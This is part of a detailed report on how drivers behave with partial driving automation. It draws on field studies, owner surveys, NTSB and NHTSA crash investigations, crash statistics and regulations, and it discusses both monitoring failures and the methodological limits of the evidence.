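IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten drivers who used a Volvo with Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are corrected figures, produced after the researchers found errors in their video coding and recoded all the Volvo footage.

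In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups, who used the cars between 2016 and 2019. Analysts coded what each driver was doing, second by second, on motorway-type roads at more than 40 km/h. They looked for tasks that need the eyes and hands, including holding a phone, using the dashboard controls, eating and grooming.

In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to do such tasks or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This behaviour had become more common since the first fortnight in two of the groups. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on from the beginning, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024).

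It is unclear why the third group differed. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, so the steering switched itself off less often and the warnings to hold the wheel were more insistent. The focus of the training had also shifted, from where the system works and what it cannot do for the first two groups to its benefits for the third. The third group had only nine people, so one or two habitual phone users could also have made much of the difference. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not be sure that the software was responsible.

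Over all the recorded driving, with and without automation, drivers in every group had both hands off the wheel for 0.7% of the time or less, so a seventeenfold increase can still leave this behavior rare. A smaller relative rise in eating, grooming and using phones or controls would add far more seconds of distraction, because those tasks took up 12 to 23% of the time.

A second IIHS and MIT study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. They drove about 19,300 km with it in a month and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or one every 5 km, according to *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reported that many of them soon learned the timing of the reminders. Drivers can thus learn in their first weeks with a car how little attention the system requires.

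Distracted drivers do not necessarily have a lighter workload. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) tested drivers before and after a period of everyday use of Level 2 automation, with a response-time task similar to the one in the Utah road experiments. The Utah team had found no difference in workload between automated and manual driving. The AAA Foundation's results suggested a higher workload under automation, though the drivers may instead have been drowsier.

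### What owners believe

Reagan's drivers had 90 minutes of individual training, and most owners get much less. IIHS surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems. According to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), 53% of GM Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

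The differences may come partly from design. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* explains that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while the other two systems required hands on the wheel almost all the time. But people may also choose a Cadillac or a Tesla because they want the car to do the driving, and a survey of owners cannot separate the two explanations.

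The same doubt applies to a later IIHS survey of 1,260 owners. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, and others switch off. Owners of cars with systems that stay on were 40 to 48% less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggested that people hesitate to step in if they then have to switch the system back on, but acknowledged that there could be many other reasons.

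Between 2019 and 2025, American drivers in general came to see driving automation as safer and increasingly preferred Level 2, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*. Malfunction was still their most common worry.

The survey respondents were not filmed, so the surveys cannot show whether owners who consider their car self-driving look away from the road more. The field studies suggest that belief only partly explains distraction. Reagan's first two groups had heard about the limits of Pilot Assist and still became more distracted over the month. His third group, which had heard more about the benefits, was distracted from the start. That fits the idea that expectations affect behaviour, but the third group also had different software.

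### Choosing when to switch it on

All these studies share a problem of method, which is that drivers decide when to use the automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people read messages for 10% of their time on open motorways and 2% in dense traffic, and that automation has no effect on this. If they use automation mainly on open motorways, the totals look like this:

| | Automation on | Automation off |
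|---|---|---|
| Hours on open motorways | 80 | 20 |
| Hours in dense traffic | 20 | 80 |
| Hours reading messages | 8.4 | 3.6 |

Drivers seem to read messages more than twice as much when they use automation, although the automation itself did not change how much they read. In Michigan, drivers' choice of when to use ACC probably also made it look safer than it was on motorways.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing driving in similar conditions. Reagan and colleagues did this by counting only motorway-type roads and leaving out slow traffic. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a Virginia Tech study of 47 Level 2 cars, found that drivers used the automation mostly on motorways but at much the same times of day as they drove in general. Comparisons therefore need more correction for road type than for time of day.

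Mood is harder to correct for. A driver who wants to answer a message may switch the automation on to do so. Without automation, the driver might have waited, or might have texted while steering by hand. These possibilities have very different consequences for safety, but the video looks the same in both cases.

Comparing whole periods, as euroFOT did, avoids part of this problem because it does not matter when in the nine months a driver switched ACC on. But this comparison dilutes the effect of a system that people use half the time, and anything else that changes between the periods, such as the weather, can affect the result.

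### Rare failures and short glances

Natural driving also contains too few emergencies to show how well people cope with them. The Michigan researchers estimated that ordinary driving over the distance covered with ACC would have had at most a 10% chance of a police-reported crash. The absence of crashes therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk.

Larger studies have the same difficulty. For the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Virginia Tech researchers lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. One of the researchers, Russell (2018), expected the drivers to cover about 357,000 km. At the Michigan rate, that distance would produce fewer than one reported crash on average, even if the automation were on throughout.

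Small failures are much more common. In 2025 engineers working for AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested five cars with systems for traffic jams. In heavy traffic, a problem that the system could not handle occurred about every 5 km, most often because another car cut in or the car did not keep to the middle of its lane (AAA Mountain West Group, 2025). Owners presumably correct most such lapses without thinking, which gives them practice, but with problems that are easy to notice and fix, unlike a stopped car that the sensors ignore.

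Researchers count glances, phone use and hands off the wheel instead of crashes, but none of these measures whether the driver could respond. On the Swedish test track, drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. A driver who glances at a screen for one second on an empty road may be just as able to respond as one who doesn't. Ten such glances last as long as one ten-second glance, but at 110 km/h the car covers 31 metres during each short glance and 306 metres during the long one. Reagan's analysts recorded what drivers were doing with their hands and devices, so a driver who held a phone while watching the road counted as distracted.

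A newer Virginia Tech project should be able to address some of these gaps. It uses data from more than 230 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, each observed for up to 18 months, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025). The researchers plan to compare driving with the automation on to driving with it available but off. They will also examine whether people switch it on because they are getting sleepy or want to do something else, and how distraction and drowsiness contribute to crashes and near-crashes.

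## Crash investigations and crash statistics

Crash investigators reconstruct what happened from the car's recorders, the road, the wreckage and the people involved. In the United States, two federal bodies do most of this work on partial automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety, collects crash reports from manufacturers and can order recalls.

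In 2026 the NTSB reported on two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that crashed eight days apart in 2024. Both drivers were using BlueCruise hands-free at night when their cars ran into stationary vehicles. In each car, a camera on the steering column had recorded where the driver was looking.

### San Antonio, February 2024

Shortly before 10 p.m., the first Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the limit was 70 mph. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by either the driver or the car.

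The driver had plenty of time to see the Honda. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The Honda was in view for the last 396 metres, or about 12 seconds. A car braking hard from that speed needs 70 metres to stop, so the driver could have started braking as late as two seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Another driver, at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

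The table shows where the Ford's driver was looking in the last five seconds. The distances assume a steady speed.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Dashboard screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Dashboard screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Dashboard screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

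The driver looked at the road for one second in total. During the first glance the Honda appeared to grow by only an eighth, which may be too little for someone to recognise in 0.4 seconds that a car ahead has stopped. By the second glance he could no longer have stopped in time, though he might still have steered around the Honda.

Such short glances are less useful when drivers don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, who showed people brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped car.

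The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. But the car had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. Investigators calculated from the camera record that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and without that record they would have had little evidence to check his account against.

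The camera also took one photograph, two seconds before impact, in which his left eye looks closed and his right eye half open. This could be a sign of drowsiness, but the gaze record shows him looking at the screen at that moment, and lowered eyes can look shut. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 in the morning, the second Ford was in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, passing through roadworks with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. It was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) when it hit a Hyundai, whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota to help. The crash killed the Toyota's driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Hyundai's driver, who was getting out. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

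According to the camera record, the Ford's driver looked ahead through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. The photograph from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators took the object to be a phone. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but the investigators could not examine the phone to confirm what she was doing with it.

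The curve of the road let a driver see the Hyundai from at least 160 metres away. At 71 mph, the Ford covered that distance in about 5 seconds. At the speed limit, it would have taken 7.9 seconds. A slower car also needs less distance to stop, which further increases the time its driver has to react. The table assumes hard braking at 8 m/s².

| | 71 mph | 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time in view | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
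| Distance needed to stop | 63 m | 25 m |
| Time left to notice and start braking | 3.0 s | 6.7 s |

Drivers in Young and Stanton's study took about 3.5 seconds to brake after an unexpected automation failure. A driver who took that long to brake from 71 mph would still have hit the Hyundai at about 34 mph, but from 45 mph would have stopped with more than 60 metres to spare.

These times assume that nothing blocked the view, which is doubtful because another car had been travelling ahead of the Ford and swerved around the stopped vehicles. The Ford's automation module kept only the last two seconds of data, so the investigators could not establish when that car had moved aside. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the Hyundai and at least start to avoid it. This finding is less certain than the one for San Antonio, where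 nothing hid the Honda.

The module's data also show that the car first recorded a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, about 15 metres away, and requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

### Two faults in the monitoring

The Ford's camera system had classified both drivers as attentive in the seconds before they crashed, for different reasons.

In San Antonio, the fault was that the system's five-second timer for looking away from the road reset after a look ahead of just 0.2 seconds. A driver could look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver's three looks at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds each, well short of the five seconds needed to trigger an alert.

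In Philadelphia, the timer did not matter because the system never registered that the driver had looked away. The software works out the direction of the driver's gaze from a camera pointed at the driver's face, but it cannot detect an object above the steering wheel that lies in that direction. To test this, investigators put a man in an identical car and had him match the driver's posture and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the dashboard, just below the glass, the system correctly recorded that he had looked away, so the eye-tracking itself worked.

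It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented either crash. The San Antonio driver got an alert eight seconds before impact that brought his eyes back to the road, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. A stricter timer would have alerted him more often, but may not have kept his eyes on the road. The Philadelphia driver had also had an alert, 26 seconds before her crash, and the NTSB thought that she probably held the phone where she did to avoid another one. The board asked Ford to count repeated short glances and to detect phones in the driver's line of sight.

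### Alcohol and overreliance

Alcohol is a serious alternative to automation as the explanation for the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash that the driver's blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal threshold of 0.08. A blood sample also contained the active ingredient of cannabis. People this drunk often crash while driving manually. Between 2020 and 2023, about 30 to 32% of US traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment.

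The NTSB named impairment first among the causes, followed by distraction that it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise, with speeding as a contributing factor. Nobody can work out from one crash how much each of these mattered. If the driver had been steering by hand, she might have put the phone down, or she might have left the road a few miles earlier. Lane centring may also have hidden a sign of her impairment by preventing the weaving that might otherwise have warned her or another driver. BlueCruise's camera was not designed to detect impairment.

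In the San Antonio crash, the Honda's driver had been drinking. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane. Police checked the Ford's driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication, but he did not have a blood test.

The board found overreliance in both crashes, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for distraction. In San Antonio, the board relied on the driver's short glances at the road, his earlier alerts and signs that he understood the system. These show that he was not watching the road and knew that he should have been, but not that he would have watched it more closely without BlueCruise, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. Inferring overreliance from his inattention is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. Comparing his glances with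 BlueCruise on and off would test the claim, but the Ford's camera system recorded gaze only when BlueCruise was engaged.

### Earlier investigations

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions about Tesla's Autopilot. The first fatal crash with partial automation that the board investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a Tesla drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the journey, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

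In January 2018, a Tesla in Culver City, California, hit a parked fire engine after the car ahead changed lanes and Autopilot accelerated into the gap. Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a driver died when his Tesla steered into a motorway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. In 2019, another Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed these three crashes partly to inattention caused by overreliance on Autopilot.

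In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a car that would eventually need no driver, but its test operator was employed to do the same job as a Level 2 driver, watching the road and taking over when necessary. She was instead watching a television programme on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but the software failed to predict her path. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's distraction and Uber's poor supervision of its operators.

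### A pressed accelerator in Texas

On 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight on where a residential street ended at a junction, crossed a lawn and went through the front wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system for city streets and motorways, had been on. The crash at first looked like another case of a driver failing to take over.

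According to the NTSB's preliminary *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the system was engaged, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph limit. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia failed to act, whereas the Texas driver made the car go faster. Neither slow detection nor waiting for the car to brake explains his acceleration. He may have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal, which also happens in cars without automation. He may also have been confused about which functions he still controlled, or he may have pressed the accelerator deliberately.

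Investigators found no mechanical defect, stuck pedal or trapped floor mat, and medical tests showed no seizure, stroke, heart attack or alcohol impairment, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Who Blamed FSD For Fatal Home Crash Charged With Manslaughter* (2026). They also found no sign of braking in the final minute. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the woman's family is suing him and Tesla.

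The data also don't establish who was steering. The headline of Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, attributes the steering to a human, but the NTSB's preliminary account mentions only the accelerator. In a car that shares control, a driver can take over the speed without taking over the steering, and may then not know which the car is still handling. Whatever happened in Katy, a driver's statement that the system was on can be true but poor evidence of what caused a crash.

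### Cases chosen because they crashed

An investigation can establish that a particular kind of failure is possible and, if the recorders worked, how it unfolded. A large sample wasn't needed to learn that Ford's timer reset after 0.2 seconds or that its camera mistook a phone for the road. Investigators could reproduce the phone fault, and it was present in every car with the same equipment. The two crashes also confirm that a driver may not respond at all outside the laboratory. Drivers in experiments might have failed to respond only because they felt safe.

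Investigations cannot show how common such failures are, or whether automation makes drivers less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ACC ignores a stopped car 10,000 times, and that the driver is watching the road in 9,000 of those cases. If 1% of the attentive drivers crash and half of the inattentive ones do, the crashes look like this:

| | Encounters | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver watching the road | 9,000 | 90 |
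| Driver not watching | 1,000 | 500 |

An investigator who examined all 590 crashes would find an inattentive driver in 85% of them, although only 10% of drivers were inattentive. The investigation would miss the 9,410 encounters in which the driver coped. The 85% figure would also be the same if drivers looked away just as often when steering by hand, so it doesn't show whether automation made them less attentive.

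The NTSB's choice of cases further limits the evidence. The agency investigates few of the many thousands of fatal road crashes each year, and it tends to choose those that raise new safety questions. Distracted drivers are prominent in its reports on partial automation partly because crashes into plainly visible objects are the sort that attract an investigation.

### What the regulator counted

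NHTSA has examined far more crashes in less detail. Its largest inquiry into Autopilot began in 2021 and ended in April 2024, after Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings to drivers. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half of them, for example because data were missing or another driver had caused the crash.

InsideEVs reports that NHTSA sorted the remaining 467 crashes into three categories. In one, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In the other two, the car left the road, either because the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering or because the surface was slippery. Accidentally switching off the steering involves confusion about who is in control, as the Texas crash may also prove to. The size of this inquiry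 suggests that the problem is not rare.

In the 211 frontal crashes, 14 people died and 49 were injured. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), and for more than ten seconds in 19. Judging by the takeover experiments, five seconds would have been enough for most drivers who were watching the road to act in time.

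But the agency had put crashes into this category because an attentive driver could have responded, so it would be circular to treat the long viewing times as a discovery about Autopilot crashes in general. The 211 cases are 45% of the crashes that the agency sorted and 22% of those it reviewed. They show that crashes like the one in San Antonio have happened many times, which the NTSB's handful of cases could not, but they do not show how often drivers of other cars hit visible objects.

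When it closed the inquiry, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's method of monitoring drivers was too weak for a system that could operate so widely. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked because, as Quartz reported, some cars had crashed after receiving the new software.

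In 2025, NHTSA began to examine a different kind of failure, in which Full Self-Driving itself had broken traffic laws. It listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Only 3 of the 44 incidents that came from complaints to the agency involved a crash or fire, compared with 11 of the 14 that came from manufacturers' mandatory reports and the media. Manufacturers only have to report crashes, while owners may also complain about frightening moments.

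In spring 2026, NHTSA also stepped up an inquiry covering 3.2 million Teslas, after crashes in which the system had not alerted drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. These crashes are real-world cases of the unannounced failures studied in experiments. Condon adds that the agency has opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's automation over the past decade, more than a dozen of them fatal.

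Another NHTSA inquiry in 2026 concerns openpilot, open-source software that owners add to an existing car with a separate device. Crashes involving such software are harder to count, because a police report that lists only the car's make and model will not show that aftermarket equipment was steering it.

### Reports that never arrive

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. A driver who brakes at the last moment switches the automation off, so if the rule counted only systems that were on at impact, many crashes that followed a late takeover would be recorded as manual.

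A manufacturer can report only the crashes it has heard about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company about it. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data did not show whether an airbag had gone off.

The totals from July 2021 to December 2025 reflect differences in what manufacturers know about their cars' crashes. Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of those in the database. Ford reported 35, and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars had transmitted. Other manufacturers also sold many cars with similar automation: more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers, not including Tesla, could steer and control their speed at once. Teslas may have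 more crashes per car, or their drivers may use the automation more, but the database cannot show whether either is true. The NTSB concluded that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

Even complete reports would not give a crash rate, which requires the distance driven:

crash rate = crashes with the system on ÷ distance driven with the system on

In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect data on the distance driven with automation on, as well as on crashes, and nine years later the agency had not done so. Data from individual crashes can also be missing. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the automation's data and road images recorded nothing about the crash, and investigators never found out why. Federal rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on.

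### Does partial automation lower crash rates?

According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving ten times safer than one with a human driver, and Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim of 85% fewer crashes. The letter questions the data behind these claims.

Comparing crashes per mile can be badly misleading because drivers choose when to use automation, as they did in the field studies. They use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Cars with automation are also newer than average, and many have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not the car is steering itself.

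Insurers avoid some of these problems by comparing cars with and without a system, instead of comparing miles driven. In a 2024 IIHS study that the NTSB summarises, Jessica Cicchino compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as collision warnings and emergency braking. Like euroFOT's comparison of whole periods, this method does not depend on when drivers switched the system on. She also allowed for other differences, such as headlight quality, because cars with more equipment may have better headlights.

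Cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. Cicchino concluded that these systems are conveniences, not safety features. In contrast, several studies have found that emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes.

This is better evidence than any collection of investigated crashes, because it includes the drivers who did not crash. It also counts against the idea that partial automation causes a large increase in crashes, since a large increase should have shown up as well. But whole-car comparisons also dilute the effect, as euroFOT's did, and can easily miss a moderate one in either direction:

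change in all crashes = share of crashes on suitable roads × share of driving there with the system on × change in crashes while it is on

Suppose that 20% of a car model's crashes happen on roads that suit the system, that drivers use it for half of their driving there, and that it prevents 30% of crashes while it is on. The model's total crashes then fall by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. If the cars with the system and the cars without it each have *N* crashes, chance alone makes the ratio between the two groups vary by roughly √(2 ÷ *N*). For a 3% difference to be twice that size, each group would need almost 9,000 crashes. A 30% increase in risk while the system is on would be just as hard to detect. Researchers can make the percentage difference larger by counting only crashes on motorways, or only the types of crash that the system could affect, but this leaves fewer crashes to count.

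The cars also predated Ford's hands-free driving system. The BMWs were from model years 2013 to 2017 and the Nissans from 2017 to 2019. Newer systems steer more smoothly and may brake for more hazards, but they also let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. The result therefore doesn't show whether a car like the two Fords crashes more or less often with BlueCruise than without it.

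## Trials and rules meant to keep the driver ready

Whether a remedy works depends on why drivers miss failures. An alert that brings drivers' eyes back to the road should prevent crashes caused by looking away. It does not address the problem when drivers watch the road but expect the car to brake, as most of those who crashed on the Swedish test track did. Only a trial that ends with the automation failing can show whether a remedy works, and many trials only count glances and alerts.

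### Alerts that drivers learn to manage

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how the 14 newcomers to Tesla's Autopilot responded to its alerts over a month. At first, the central screen silently showed an icon, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the car sounded one tone, and soon afterwards two. In the last stage it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

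| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 km | Escalated alerts per 1,000 km | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 176 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 204 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 206 | 0.9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the car made a noise, ending 98% of the alerts in the silent stage, after three seconds on average. But they triggered more reminders each week because they spent more time looking away and doing other things. The share of time they had both hands off the wheel around a silent reminder was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first.

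The researchers concluded that drivers can learn a system's rules, so stricter rules could teach safer habits. That is plausible, but the study had no group driving without reminders. The Volvo drivers in the other IIHS and MIT study also became more distracted over a month, so the Tesla drivers might have become even more distracted if the car had never prompted them. The researchers did not stage a failure, so the study can't show whether a driver who responds to an icon within three seconds would also notice a stopped car.

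The lockout is the harshest of these measures, and there is little evidence on it. One person had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the weekly decline may mostly reflect that person's behavior. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds.

Slowing a car to a stop in its lane also creates a hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla redacted its account of each crash in its reports to the regulator, so it is not public whether unanswered alerts led to the stops. Other cars' ACC may not respond to a stationary car in a motorway lane.

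### Sensing hands or sensing eyes

The Teslas in that study used force on the steering wheel to measure attention, which is a poor proxy. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands. Drivers could also clear a reminder without looking up. They did so with a knee or another part of the body 126 times, and by rolling a control on the wheel 554 times. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that drivers will learn to nudge the wheel every few seconds if the car treats that as paying attention, according to Malay Mail (2024).

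A camera comes closer to measuring the driver's readiness, and carmakers can repair faults like those in Ford's system, which classed drivers looking at a phone as looking at the road. But even a perfect gaze camera would have classed nearly all of the test-track drivers as attentive in the last two seconds before they hit the object. Cameras can therefore help when drivers look away, but they do little for drivers who are watching the road and waiting for the car to act.

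### Steering, practice and training

Shared steering is meant to keep the driver involved in steering. The motor and the driver both apply force to the wheel, so the driver contributes to every bend and feels the motor's input. A rule that only requires hands to rest on the wheel did not reduce crashes on the test track. The experiments by Strand and Desmond and their colleagues support giving drivers real work, but they tested drivers who did all the steering rather than sharing it. ACC drivers also do all their own steering, and they still ran into the queue in Nilsson's study.

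Another idea is to hand a task back to the person from time to time. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a laboratory flight task like the one in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment. People who had done the monitored job by hand for ten minutes were better afterwards at catching malfunctions that the automation missed. The manual period improved the response to failure itself, but the task was done at a computer and nobody had to act within three seconds.

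Each handback on a motorway would also cause a period of unsteady steering, which lasted more than half a minute in the Leeds simulator, but researchers have not yet measured the benefit of handbacks on the road.

Training has worked less well. Drivers crashed on the test track despite classroom lessons, and the Tesla newcomers still became less attentive after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Drivers seem to learn more when they experience ACC's limits in a simulator, but knowing a limit does not ensure that they recognise it in time.

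### Showing what the car has missed

If drivers crash because they wrongly expect the car to act, the most direct remedy is to show them that it won't. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, a second saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

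Each driver then met six hazards that the car would not stop for, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and no alarm sounded. Each time, the hazard had no box around it, the green line ran straight through it, or both. A driver who noticed this could tell that the car was not going to stop.

The boxes improved drivers' self-rated situation awareness the most, and the planned path increased trust the most. The analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. This is one of the few trials to test a remedy against unannounced failures, and its result fits Norman's argument that automation needs better feedback. But only 12 people used each display, half by day and half by night. More trust isn't clearly a benefit either, since the test-track drivers who crashed all reported high trust in the car. Drivers also have to notice when a box is missing,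 which is easy to overlook.

Six failures in one session put people on their guard, so the displays might help less when a failure surprises a car's owner. The simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) has the same weakness. The car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had told participants that the system might detect objects falsely. A stronger test would let drivers use a display for some weeks before a single failure.

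### Ten seconds at Level 3

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the international rule for Level 3 lane keeping. It applies on roads that have a barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation requires at least ten seconds between the takeover request and the moment the car may begin to stop by itself, but it does not guarantee the driver a fixed amount of time before a hazard. During those ten seconds the car must keep driving, and it must escalate the request within four seconds of issuing it, including with a vibration or jolt. If the driver still does not respond, the car brakes to a halt, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

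For a foreseeable event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 metres before the event. For an unforeseen event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver far less than ten seconds. The car then has to avoid the collision itself, braking fully if necessary. Bainbridge recommended this division of labour, with an automatic response to anything that develops within seconds.

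The ten seconds allowed for a planned handover is longer than the eight at which drivers in one earlier experiment no longer differed significantly from manual drivers. Under the illustrative curve used earlier, with an average takeover time of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, about one driver in 370 would not have acted after ten seconds, compared with one in 50 after seven. With an average of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, about one in 70 would not have acted after ten seconds. These late drivers would be in a car that was braking to a halt rather than heading for an obstacle.

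The experiments give less support to two other parts of the rule. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but the Leeds experiment suggests they need longer to steer steadily again. The car must switch off films on its own screen when it issues a takeover request, but it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand. Handheld devices delayed takeovers more than fixed screens did.

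The rule must also deal with drivers who fall asleep. The car must find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, after at most 15 more seconds, request a takeover. A driver who nods off could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. This is less alarming than it would be at Level 2 because the car does the driving throughout.

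### Wider permission at Level 2

Level 2 cars in Europe come under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The car must check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, warn a driver who disengages, and stop if the driver does not respond. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that a better system makes overreliance more likely, that monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind, and that no rule can guarantee drivers will read and understand the educational material carmakers must supply.

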